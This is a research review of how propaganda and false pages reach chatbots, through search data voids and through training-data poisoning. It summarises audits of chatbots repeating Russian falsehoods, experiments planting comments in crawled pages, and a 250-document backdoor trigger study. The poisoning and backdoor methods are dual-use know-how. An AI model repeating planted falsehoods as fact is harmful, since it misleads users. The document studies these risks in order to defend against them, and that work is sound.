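This is good evidence that gaps in coverage matter, but it does not rule out grooming. A network that translates millions of articles into dozens of languages will fill many gaps without targeting any of them. The test also could not detect grooming through training, because a model can repeat a claim it learned in training without linking to anything. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding Pravda pages in Common Crawl.

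Data voids also explain why chatbots linked to Pravda better than they explain why chatbots repeated false claims. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 and never linked to Pravda. Those errors may have come from other websites or from training, or the model may have made them up.

Links to Pravda were uncommon overall, but Copilot supplied 28 of the 34, and for three of the questions it linked to Pravda all eight times. Most answers with links did not support the claim, but about a third of those presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives an invented story credibility.

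The two sides partly agree, despite their contrasting headlines. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's coverage of AI and foreign influence, also says that propagandists exploit data voids. According to NPR, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, independently found that AI tools make more errors where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

They disagree more about remedies. Alyukov's team want more journalism and research on neglected subjects, and warnings when a search finds few reliable sources. Sadeghi recommends giving chatbots lists of the kind NewsGuard sells, covering debunked claims and websites to avoid.

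Blocking the Pravda sites alone would achieve little. When NewsGuard repeated its test in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian falsehoods and cited other propaganda sites instead. In *SWARM* (2026), trained readers checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for support of Russian propaganda. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported it, because mainstream sites carried such material too. Language models that classified each page by its content did better, although smaller ones often misclassified pages about a propaganda claim as endorsing it.

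False claims can also reach a chatbot through a usually reliable source. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites. A chatbot that avoids those sites may still use the Wikipedia articles that cite them.

### From refusing to answering

In 2024, developers had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics, according to Axios. That changed as developers added web search. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of prompts that ten chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while the share of answers with false claims rose from 18% to 35%.

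The rise is smaller if refusals are left out. Of the prompts that the chatbots answered, 26% got false answers in 2024 (18 out of 69) and 35% in 2025. The chatbots also debunked false stories more often, in 65% of all prompts, up from 51%.

The choice of months also affects the comparison. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a false-claim rate of 20%, so most of the apparent rise over a year appeared between July and August. The August audit used only ten false claims, according to Euronews (2025), so one or two especially persuasive ones can noticeably shift the average.

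### The NPR test of July 2026

NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on foreign propaganda using 15 false stories that had appeared since December 2025. For each story, researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They asked these 30 questions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and collected results from four search engines.

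On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the beginning, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI fell short when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It did say that it could find no official confirmation, but not until the sixth paragraph, which many readers would not reach.

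To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant results on its first page repeated it. Chatbots failed less often, even though a search engine needed only one sound link to pass. Both linked to state-controlled or state-aligned media at broadly similar rates, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they used the pages they found.

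The search engines' AI summaries did worse than both on this measure, although they debunked a majority of the stories overall. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. These rates are based on few cases, because Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions.

Google objected that many "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said its answers are grounded in search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Google's point about rarity is fair for estimating how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, but someone who has just seen a false story may well ask this kind of question.

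Google updated some of its responses after the test, and Bing stopped showing summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with Microsoft. Repeating the test with the same questions might therefore show an improvement that does not extend to new stories.

It is hard to say whether chatbots have become better at debunking false claims since 2025. NPR's debunk rate of about 75% is far above the 48% in NewsGuard's Pravda audit, but NPR used no malicious prompts and tested only the six most popular chatbots in the US. NewsGuard had also measured 75% in July 2025, using all three prompt styles, including malicious ones.

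Lin and Blachez (2026) report similar results in a more recent audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly by declining to answer. A chatbot that declines leaves the user uninformed but does not spread the falsehood.

### One page on an empty subject

These audits measure how chatbots handle stories already circulating, but nobody controls what else is online about those stories. Guerra and colleagues created their own data voids by inventing 56 harmless falsehoods, such as a claim that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red, and publishing one page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone.

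The pages appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. Nearly all of these answers cited the page, but a few used its content without a link or only listed it. The 15 pages on the least visible sites never appeared. Excluding those pages, the rate was 42%.

A chatbot can cite or use a page without endorsing its claim, so the team looked for warnings, such as a remark that no other source confirmed the claim, in the 149 answers that cited or used a page. Only 26.8% of these answers included a warning. The table combines the results for the three chatbots.

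| Tone of the question | Page appeared | Answers using its content that carried a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31% | 16% |
| Excited | 34% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 41% |

A sceptical tone made warnings more likely but barely reduced how often the page appeared. The choice of chatbot made no clear difference to whether a page appeared. False claims tied to breaking news appeared most often, and conspiracy theories least often. The team suggest that loaded questions may trigger safeguards, while invented details about breaking news can be attached to a real event.

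The missing warnings are more worrying than the 31%. If only one page explains a term, a chatbot can reasonably report what the page says, as long as it tells the user that nothing else supports it. In this experiment, 109 of the 504 answers (22%) passed on invented material without such a warning.

The results do not show how many people would encounter a page like this. Every question already contained the invented claim or term, so a propagandist would first have to get people to ask about it. But the team published only one page for each claim, and several pages that appeared to confirm one another might have been more persuasive.

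Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes another experiment, in which four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week of its publication. The other topics the researchers tried mostly did not appear in the tools' answers.

### When AI writes the false pages

The audit of 2024 that Sadeghi reports shows the two feedback loops joining without any training. John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Moscow, had built a network of 167 websites posing as local news outlets, with names such as "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post". The sites used AI to generate articles. NewsGuard put 19 of their false stories to ten chatbots, which gave 570 answers:

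| Response | Answers |
|---|---|
| Stated the falsehood as fact | 152 |
| Repeated it with a caveat | 29 |
| Debunked it | 245 |
| Declined to answer | 144 |

People chose the falsehoods, AI helped turn them into news articles, and chatbots then presented some of the stories as fact, citing the fake newspapers as authorities. Sadeghi thinks the chatbots' own technology probably helped write the articles, but the audit did not establish which models Dougan used.

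Sadeghi writes that NewsGuard has documented Russian and Chinese state media citing chatbot answers to support unsubstantiated claims. Chatbots can then find the state media reports through search, continuing the loop.

### Do search tools favour AI-written pages?

A general preference for AI-written pages would give a few models' habits and errors more influence over answers, even though most of these pages are not propaganda. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots. Of the 19,154 cited pages that the researchers could read, the detector Pangram classified about 16% as AI-generated.

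The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These figures are probably too low, because they are shares of all cited pages, including those the team could not read. If a quarter of ChatGPT's cited pages were unreadable, as in the whole sample, its share among readable pages would be about 10%.

The overall 16% is lower than the estimate by Visokay and colleagues that 23.6% of all web pages, and 32.8% of English ones, contain AI text. But Pangram missed 31% of the articles in a test on sites known for AI-generated news. If it missed the same share here, the corrected figure would be about 23%. The two studies also counted different things, since Visokay's team included pages that AI had only edited. Together, these figures give no sign that chatbots strongly favour AI-written pages.

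AI-generated pages mostly enter answers from obscure websites. The 25 sites that the chatbots cited most often supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. Questions about subjects that get little coverage may therefore be the most likely to bring up such pages.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, ran a fairer test of preference by offering search tools both human and AI pages on each of 1,000 questions. They started with ten pages from Google for each question and gradually added up to 20 articles that GPT-5-nano had written from those pages. BM25, which ranks pages by matching keywords, and a second system that uses a language model then each picked the ten best.

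| AI share of available pages | AI share of the top ten, BM25 | AI share of the top ten, language model |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% |

A system with no preference would have produced equal shares, but the AI articles had two advantages. The team had told the model to write like a search-optimisation specialist, and 67% of its articles contained the correct answer, compared with 52% of the original pages. The accuracy of the final answers stayed close to 70% throughout, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not notice that its chatbot had come to rely mostly on rewritten versions of the same few sources.

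Yu and colleagues also tested AI articles with deliberately altered facts. When these made up two-thirds of the available pages, they filled 19% of BM25's top ten results, while the language model excluded nearly all of them. It may have done so because the articles seemed less relevant, not necessarily because it detected the errors, since they had begun as clickbait and did not draw on the original pages.

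*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) summarises several other experiments in which ranking models preferred AI-written passages to human-written ones with similar meanings. It argues that the models learn this preference during training, when relevant passages happen to share superficial features with AI text.

Not all ranking models favour AI text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that training on MS MARCO, a popular collection of search questions and answers, consistently made models favour AI text. Training on another human-written collection made them favour human text, and training on a third had no consistent effect. A commercial search tool could therefore favour either kind of text, depending on its training data.

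## How false documents change a model through training

A false web page can also affect a chatbot through training, and the effect can last after the page is gone. Placing material in training data to change how a model behaves is called data poisoning.

A false page matters only if it gets into a training corpus and training on it changes the model's answers. The first condition is much easier to prove, because anyone can search an open corpus. Measuring the page's effect means training one model with it and another without it.

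### From a comment box to a corpus

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders can get false material into widely used datasets. Many developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before then keeps it permanently. The team conservatively estimated that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5% of the articles in a copy of the English Wikipedia if nothing else had stopped them. The study did not test whether such edits would change the facts a language model gives.

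Wikipedia is also a tiny part of most corpora. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary websites where strangers can comment on articles. They took pages that Common Crawl had already saved, replaced the comments with test passages, and ran the pages through the software that prepared Olmo 3's training data. They posted nothing on real sites. The table applies their results to a million crawled pages.

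| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages, so the chance that a planted comment reaches the corpus is

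0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus, so comments could affect about twice as many documents as the whole of Wikipedia provides.

This comparison is rough. The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus, so the share of the corpus would be higher. But the test passages averaged fewer than 40 words, far less text than a typical encyclopedia article. The calculation also assumes that someone could plant a comment on any page with comments, although many sites have moderators or spam filters. The true success rate is probably well below 0.13%.

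The filters give little protection because they evaluate each page as a whole. If a comment under a good article about coastal walks claims that the Cape Orrin lighthouse opened in 1791, the comment passes because the article is good. The filters passed 7.2% of the original comments and only a slightly smaller share of the planted ones.

Many developers now rewrite pages with a language model, but this removes only some of the planted material. In a separate test by Graf's team, rewriting removed strings of gibberish but left about two-thirds of the false claims written in normal prose.

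### How much of the effect remains after instruction training

The team then trained five small models from scratch on web text from Olmo 3's corpus. They mixed in short passages that always favoured one of two rivals: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. To test a model, they took statements favouring the promoted company, swapped the two names, and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. For an unbiased model, the version favouring the promoted company would be more probable about half the time.

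The table shows how much the passages raised that rate when they made up 0.1% of the training tokens. Instruction training, the first step of post-training, used example answers that contained no planted material.

| Parameters | Increase before instruction training | Increase afterwards | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
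| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

A dose of 0.1% is very large for a single claim. It is more than twice Wikipedia's share of the tokens in Olmo 3's final mix.

Much smaller doses also had an effect at first. At 0.001%, the preference rose by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 points in the largest. This may be because larger models train on more text, so the same percentage gave the largest model 20 times as many planted tokens. After instruction training, the increase in the largest model was between 2.3 and 3.3 points at every dose. Increases this small are hard to distinguish from chance with only 20 test questions for each pair of companies.

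These passages also looked like chat transcripts, with labels for the user and the assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Passages without the labels looked more like real comments and were about as effective before instruction training, but afterwards they had no measurable effect on the two largest models.

An earlier experiment found a more durable effect. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were invented chats. Some chats promoted a product, and others stated falsehoods. The effect was still measurable after instruction training and then preference training. In one example, the largest model answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California. But the invented chats totaled 100 million tokens, far more than a few mistaken web pages would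 supply.

### Why 250 documents can be enough for a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents in the training data, but not 100, were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. The researchers tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 documents were enough for both the smallest and the largest, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

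The result matters for security, but it doesn't show that 250 pages can change a model's answer about a fact. The trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so almost every document that contains it teaches the model the same response. This is probably why adding clean text did not dilute the effect. But a false date for a famous lighthouse competes with every page that gives the right one.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the findings hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's research group on disinformation, therefore overstates the study when it cites it as showing that 250 documents can compromise the answers of very large models. Further training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor, as it gradually did in a second experiment where a trigger made the model switch from English to German.

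The study may still be relevant to obscure subjects. If nobody else has written about Cape Orrin, no other pages contradict a false page about it, just as no other documents contradict what a model learns about a trigger phrase. A fixed number of false pages might then be enough however large the rest of the corpus is, but Souly and colleagues did not test this.

### A false answer and a wrong decision

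Most experiments on planted falsehoods use direct questions about the altered fact. Tian and Rizoiu (*Misinformation Without Triggers*, 2026) also tested what happens when a model has to use the fact. They continued training eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on the same number of true statements.

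When the team asked for a capital directly, the models preferred the false one to the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The team then had each model take part in a guessing game:

1. Software lays out eight city cards, including the true capital, the false one and six others.
2. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities.
3. It picks the card that best fits the answers.

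For France, four of the seven questions separate Paris from Berlin. The software can choose Berlin over Paris only if at least three of those answers favour Berlin, or two if a tie-break does too. A model that consistently treated Berlin as the capital would therefore lead the software to Berlin every time. That rarely happened, as these results for five of the models show.

| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False capital chosen in the game, after true and false training | Correct choices in the game, after true and false training |
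|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

Across all eight models, choices of the false capital rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, possibly because the models had mostly learned to complete a particular kind of sentence. "The capital of France is" closely resembles the training statements, unlike a question about four cities.

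Training on the false documents also caused mistakes with no obvious connection to Berlin. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so checking only for the planted answer would miss most of the damage. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the combination may fit Rome best.

False statements could also change a model's choices in the games when its direct answer stayed correct. After training on half as many false statements, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which a correct choice changed to the false capital. Only about three such changes occurred between two models that had both trained on true statements. In those 15 cases, the false statements had weakened the model's preference for the true capital without reversing it.

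A broad knowledge test would hardly have revealed any of this. Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower on such a test after training on false statements, but the copy trained on true statements fell almost as much. The false content accounted for only 0.31 points of the drop, which could easily be chance.

Tian and Rizoiu mention one earlier study that looked beyond direct answers, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Alber and colleagues used a blinded clinical review to assess harm in passages the models wrote. Testing whole passages is closer to how people use chatbots, since a patient is more likely to read a full explanation than to choose between two options.

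### A story that outlasts its number

Tian and Rizoiu also worked with a false claim that had actually circulated. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires.

The team trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, corrected versions of those posts, or unrelated text. They did each training run three times and gave every resulting model 12 writing tasks about the fires, for a total of 36 answers per kind of text.

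Models trained on the misleading posts wrote about arson arrests in 15 of the 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after unrelated text. Most of the 15 answers came from tasks that never mentioned arson. Only seven gave the number 183, while others reported 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

The team rewrote the posts with every combination of number and wording to find out which part of them had taught the model the story. Each version produced 12 answers.

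| Training text | Answers that mention arson arrests | Answers that give 183 |
|---|---|---|
| "Arrests for arson", with the correct count of 24 | 7 | not reported |
| "Arrests for arson", with the false count of 183 | 8 | not reported |
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires, with 183 | 0 | 5 |

The models learned the number and the story separately. One model gave the right number, 24, but said those people had been "arrested for arson". If a fact-checker corrected only the figure in a post, a model trained on that post could still learn the false story.

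The false number, 183, also affected the models' answers after they had mostly stopped repeating it. The team asked how many people had faced charges over deliberate fires and checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. Early in training, 22 of 48 replies gave 183, and by the end only 3 did. But the share of wrong results on the two checks rose from 81% to 90%, because the models gave other large numbers instead. This test is less convincing than the writing tasks, because models trained on unrelated text were also wrong 71% of the time, and no final model in any group gave the correct number, 24.

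These results come from one story and one model. The three runs trained on the same misleading posts varied widely, producing two, five and eight false accounts out of 12 each. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text, far more than they would in a real corpus.

### Correcting a model by further training

A model can repeat a learned falsehood more often after further training on other material. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, the model gave a false capital in 121 of 165 answers before the extra training and in 146 afterward, even though that training left out the countries concerned.

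Training on the correct facts worked much better for direct questions. Afterwards, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. But in the game they chose correctly only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking one of the eight cards at random. Models that had never trained on the false statements scored 88.4% in the game after the same training on correct facts.

The corrected models chose the planted capital in only 25 of 825 games, so the false capitals themselves were not the reason for their poor results. Even when Paris and Berlin were in the same group of four, so that either belief would lead to the same answer, they were right only 39% of the time, compared with 86% for the models without a history of false training. Two rounds of contradictory training had apparently damaged their general ability to answer yes-or-no questions about capitals.

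This failure came from an extreme setting in which false statements had replaced the true ones. When the team instead added false statements alongside true ones, which is much closer to the web, correction restored the direct answers but slightly lowered accuracy in the game, from 88.8% to 82.7%. In Llama and Gemma models, the extra training damaged performance in the game even when the model had never seen the falsehoods.

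It may be better to include corrections in the training data from the start. NPR reports that Morgan Wack and other researchers found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false stories. For Cape Orrin, that would mean publishing a page that gives the correct date, 1871, and explains where 1791 came from. The bushfire experiment suggests that the page should correct the whole story, not just the date.

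### Propaganda in Common Crawl

These experiments use planted text in known amounts. For actual propaganda, researchers can count pages in open archives, but they usually cannot find out which pages a company trained on.

DFRLab searched Common Crawl for articles from the English-language site of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that chatbots sometimes cite. It found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 pages would be only about 0.002% of a single monthly Common Crawl release, but they could still influence what a model learns about narrow claims that few other sites discuss.

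DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models, but it could not test whether they do. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Instead, the researchers gave the model the first sentence of older articles and checked whether it continued them word for word:

- It reproduced most of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023.
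- It did not reproduce articles from "Reliable Russian News", part of a Russian operation known as Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It did not reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites. Common Crawl had saved only empty page frames, because its crawler does not run the scripts that load the text.

Reproducing the RT article is good evidence that Meta trained the model on its text, perhaps from copies on other sites, but the model might not present the claim as true to someone who asked about the laboratories. If a model fails to reproduce an article, that is only weak evidence that the article was missing from the training data, because models mostly memorise text that they have trained on many times.

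At least one developer has tried to keep such material out: *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda from a model's training data.

Openly state-run media supply far more text than the Pravda network. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a large open corpus built from Common Crawl, for state and public media. They separated outlets under government editorial control from independent ones such as the BBC. The controlled outlets' share of English pages from both groups rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

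Most of this change came from the loss of independent pages. The total shrank over the same period, from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying the total by the controlled share gives the controlled outlets about 0.14% of English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump in share to publishers blocking crawlers. The figures also depend on how outlets are classified. The team used classifications from 2025, when their source moved American broadcasters such as Voice of America into the controlled group. With labels from 2022, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

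State media supply a far larger share of pages in some smaller languages. They account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and more than half of those come from controlled outlets. The share is 7.8% for Belarusian and 6.4% for Scottish Gaelic, but all of the Scottish Gaelic share comes from independent broadcasters. These percentages don't measure how many pages are false, because even controlled outlets publish plenty of accurate news.

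### State media and chatbot answers

The best evidence that state media change chatbot answers comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers collected Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts, along with articles from an official news app. They then searched CulturaX, another open corpus, for long passages with the same wording.

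About 1.64% of its Chinese documents matched, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

Commercial models had probably trained on such text as well. When the team gave them the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, the models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from Chinese web pages.

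Waight and colleagues continued training Llama 2 13B, an open model whose original training data included little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. Other state-controlled news and general Chinese web pages had weaker effects in the same direction. The original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country.

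This effect survived instruction training in English, unlike most of the preference for Citroen or Boeing in Graf's larger models. One likely reason is that the articles made up a large part of the Chinese text the model had trained on. The articles also came near the end of its training, whereas Graf's team spread their passages throughout.

Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without state media, so the team compared languages. They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English and translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants then compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer first given in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that had nothing to do with China. An automatic comparison found the same tendency in GPT-4o and two Claude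 models, including on questions that real users had asked.

The pattern extends beyond China to other countries with less press freedom, where models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English. This comparison covered 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere. Waight and colleagues used models that were new in 2026 to reproduce the results on memorised phrases, on Chinese and English answers, and on the 37 countries.

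State media are a plausible cause, but the comparison between languages cannot separate their effect from that of other causes. People who write in Chinese may describe China more favourably for other reasons, and censorship removes criticism from the web without adding any propaganda. Companies may also put less effort into post-training in smaller languages. The team acknowledge that no single study settles the matter, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six of their studies.

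The measured effect is also mostly a change in tone. A model can describe a government more warmly without stating anything false, so a fact-checker who examined each claim might find nothing to correct.

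## Filtering and checking training data

Before training on a page, a developer can ask whether AI wrote it, whether it is good text, and whether it is true. The answers can come in any combination, as in four imaginary pages about the Cape Orrin lighthouse, which opened in 1871.

| Page | AI-written? | Good text? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rambling, misspelt blog post by a keeper's grandson, with 1871 | No | No | Yes |
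| A polished local history, with 1791 | No | Yes | No |
| A chatbot's clear summary of the harbour records, with 1871 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot's travel article, with 1791 | Yes | Yes | No |

A filter against AI text would keep the polished history, which has the wrong date, and remove the accurate summary. A quality filter would drop only the grandson's post, which has the right date and reads least like chatbot writing. Quality filters also score each page as a whole, so a false comment under a good article can pass. Separating the true pages from the false ones would require checking the date itself, which is the hardest check to automate.

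### How detectors recognise AI text

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. They run it through a language model and record the probability that the model assigns to each word. Chatbots tend to produce words to which other models also assign high probability, so detectors classify unusually predictable text as probably AI-written.

Myakala and colleagues summarise several refinements of this idea. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and measures how much less probable the passage becomes. Binoculars compares the scores of two closely related models to account for subjects that make any text surprising. Other detectors learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing.

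Detectors that flag predictable text as AI-written are most likely to make mistakes on predictable human writing. Lawyers reuse standard clauses, and doctors fill in notes with stock phrases. Someone writing in a second language may rely on common words and simple sentences. A famous speech can also look AI-written, because it appeared many times in the scoring model's training data.

### Screening a whole corpus

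*SynthSentry*, the method that Myakala's team developed, tests whether a whole collection differs from text known to predate chatbots. It uses three features:

- Variety of vocabulary, based on the number of different words divided by the total number.
- How steeply the frequency of word sequences falls from common ones to rare ones.
- How much three small language models disagree about the predictability of each document. They tend to disagree less about AI text.

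If the features were unrelated, the contamination score would be

score = √(a² + b² + c²)

where a, b and c are the corpus's distances from the clean average, in standard deviations. Distances of 2, 1 and 2 would give a score of 3. The actual formula, the Mahalanobis distance, also adjusts for correlations so that overlapping features do not count twice.

The tests were very small. In one, the team built 36 corpora of 20 documents each from a handful of clean sentences and repetitive templates. The score ranked the corpora by contamination with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Vocabulary alone achieved 0.97, so combining the features did not help. However, such crude templates are easy to recognise by their vocabulary.

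A second test used text from four small language models, in sets of 12 clean and 12 generated documents. The generated document got the higher score in 82% to 96% of pairs, depending on which model generated it. None of the scoring models came from the same family as the model that generated the text.

The false positive rate depended heavily on how the team set the threshold. A simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean documents flagged 21% of the encyclopaedic, legal and clinical ones. When the team set the threshold on a separate clean sample, the rate was between 4.4% and 6.7% for every type of text. But the "legal" and "clinical" documents also came from templates, so the test does not measure the error rate for real contracts or medical notes.

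Screening with the models is also slow. Running all three on a billion tokens would take between 155 and 294 days on one processor core without optimisation, while the two word-based features would take less than three hours. Using the models only on borderline parts of a corpus cut the computing time by about 62%. Graphics processors would cut it further, but the team had none to test.

### A filter applied to a million documents

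Suppose a corpus has 1 million documents, of which 10% are AI-written. A detector catches 90% of the AI documents and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Removed | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| Left | 891,000 | 10,000 |

The filter reduces the AI share from 10% to 1.1% but also removes 1% of the human text. That is worthwhile if the 9,000 lost human documents are a random selection. But if 20,000 of the human documents were contracts and the detector flagged 21% of them, the filter would remove 4,200 contracts. Almost half of the lost human documents would then come from about 2% of the human text. Filtering could therefore remove rare kinds of writing faster than the AI text would have, even though it is meant to protect them.

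When AI text is rarer, the filter also removes more human documents for each AI document it catches. If only 1% of the documents were AI-written, the same detector would remove 9,000 AI documents and 9,900 human ones. So it makes little sense to run such a filter on web pages saved before chatbots existed.

The 10,000 AI documents that remain are probably those that read most like human writing. They may be harmless for style, but passing the detector isn't evidence that they are factually accurate.

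Myakala's team also found that a model can lose facts when a developer removes too much data. They hid eight invented facts in a small collection that was 70% synthetic, removed the most suspicious parts first, and trained a model on the rest. The model still recalled nearly all the facts after they removed 60% of the collection. At 75%, recall fell to six facts in one version and five in the other, because they were now deleting the documents that contained the missing facts.

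### Keeping only answers that pass a test

Developers who generate synthetic data on purpose can produce many candidates and keep the best. Feng's team tested this with a small model that calculates eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. The model's usual answer was within 1% of the correct one for 20% of the matrices. When the model produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that close for 60% of the matrices. But the candidate that the model rated most probable was correct only 19% of the time, so the model's own ratings did not help to pick out the good answers.

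A separate checker, or verifier, can help even if it makes mistakes. Let p be the share of generated answers that are wrong, φ the share of right answers that the verifier keeps, and ψ the share of wrong answers that it keeps. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the kept data if

(1 − p) × φ > p × ψ

which is the same as

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng's team call this limit the breakdown point. For a simple problem with two categories and unlimited data, they prove that a model trained on the kept answers has 100% accuracy below the limit and 0% above it.

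Without checking, right answers outnumber wrong ones in the training data only if fewer than 50% of the generated answers are wrong. A verifier that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises that limit to 75%. For example, if 700 of 1,000 answers are wrong, this verifier keeps 270 right answers and 210 wrong ones, so even a poor generator can supply useful data.

This reasoning works best when the errors are scattered. If a generator always wrongly dates the Cape Orrin lighthouse to 1791 and the verifier accepts the date, a majority of right answers on other subjects will not correct it.

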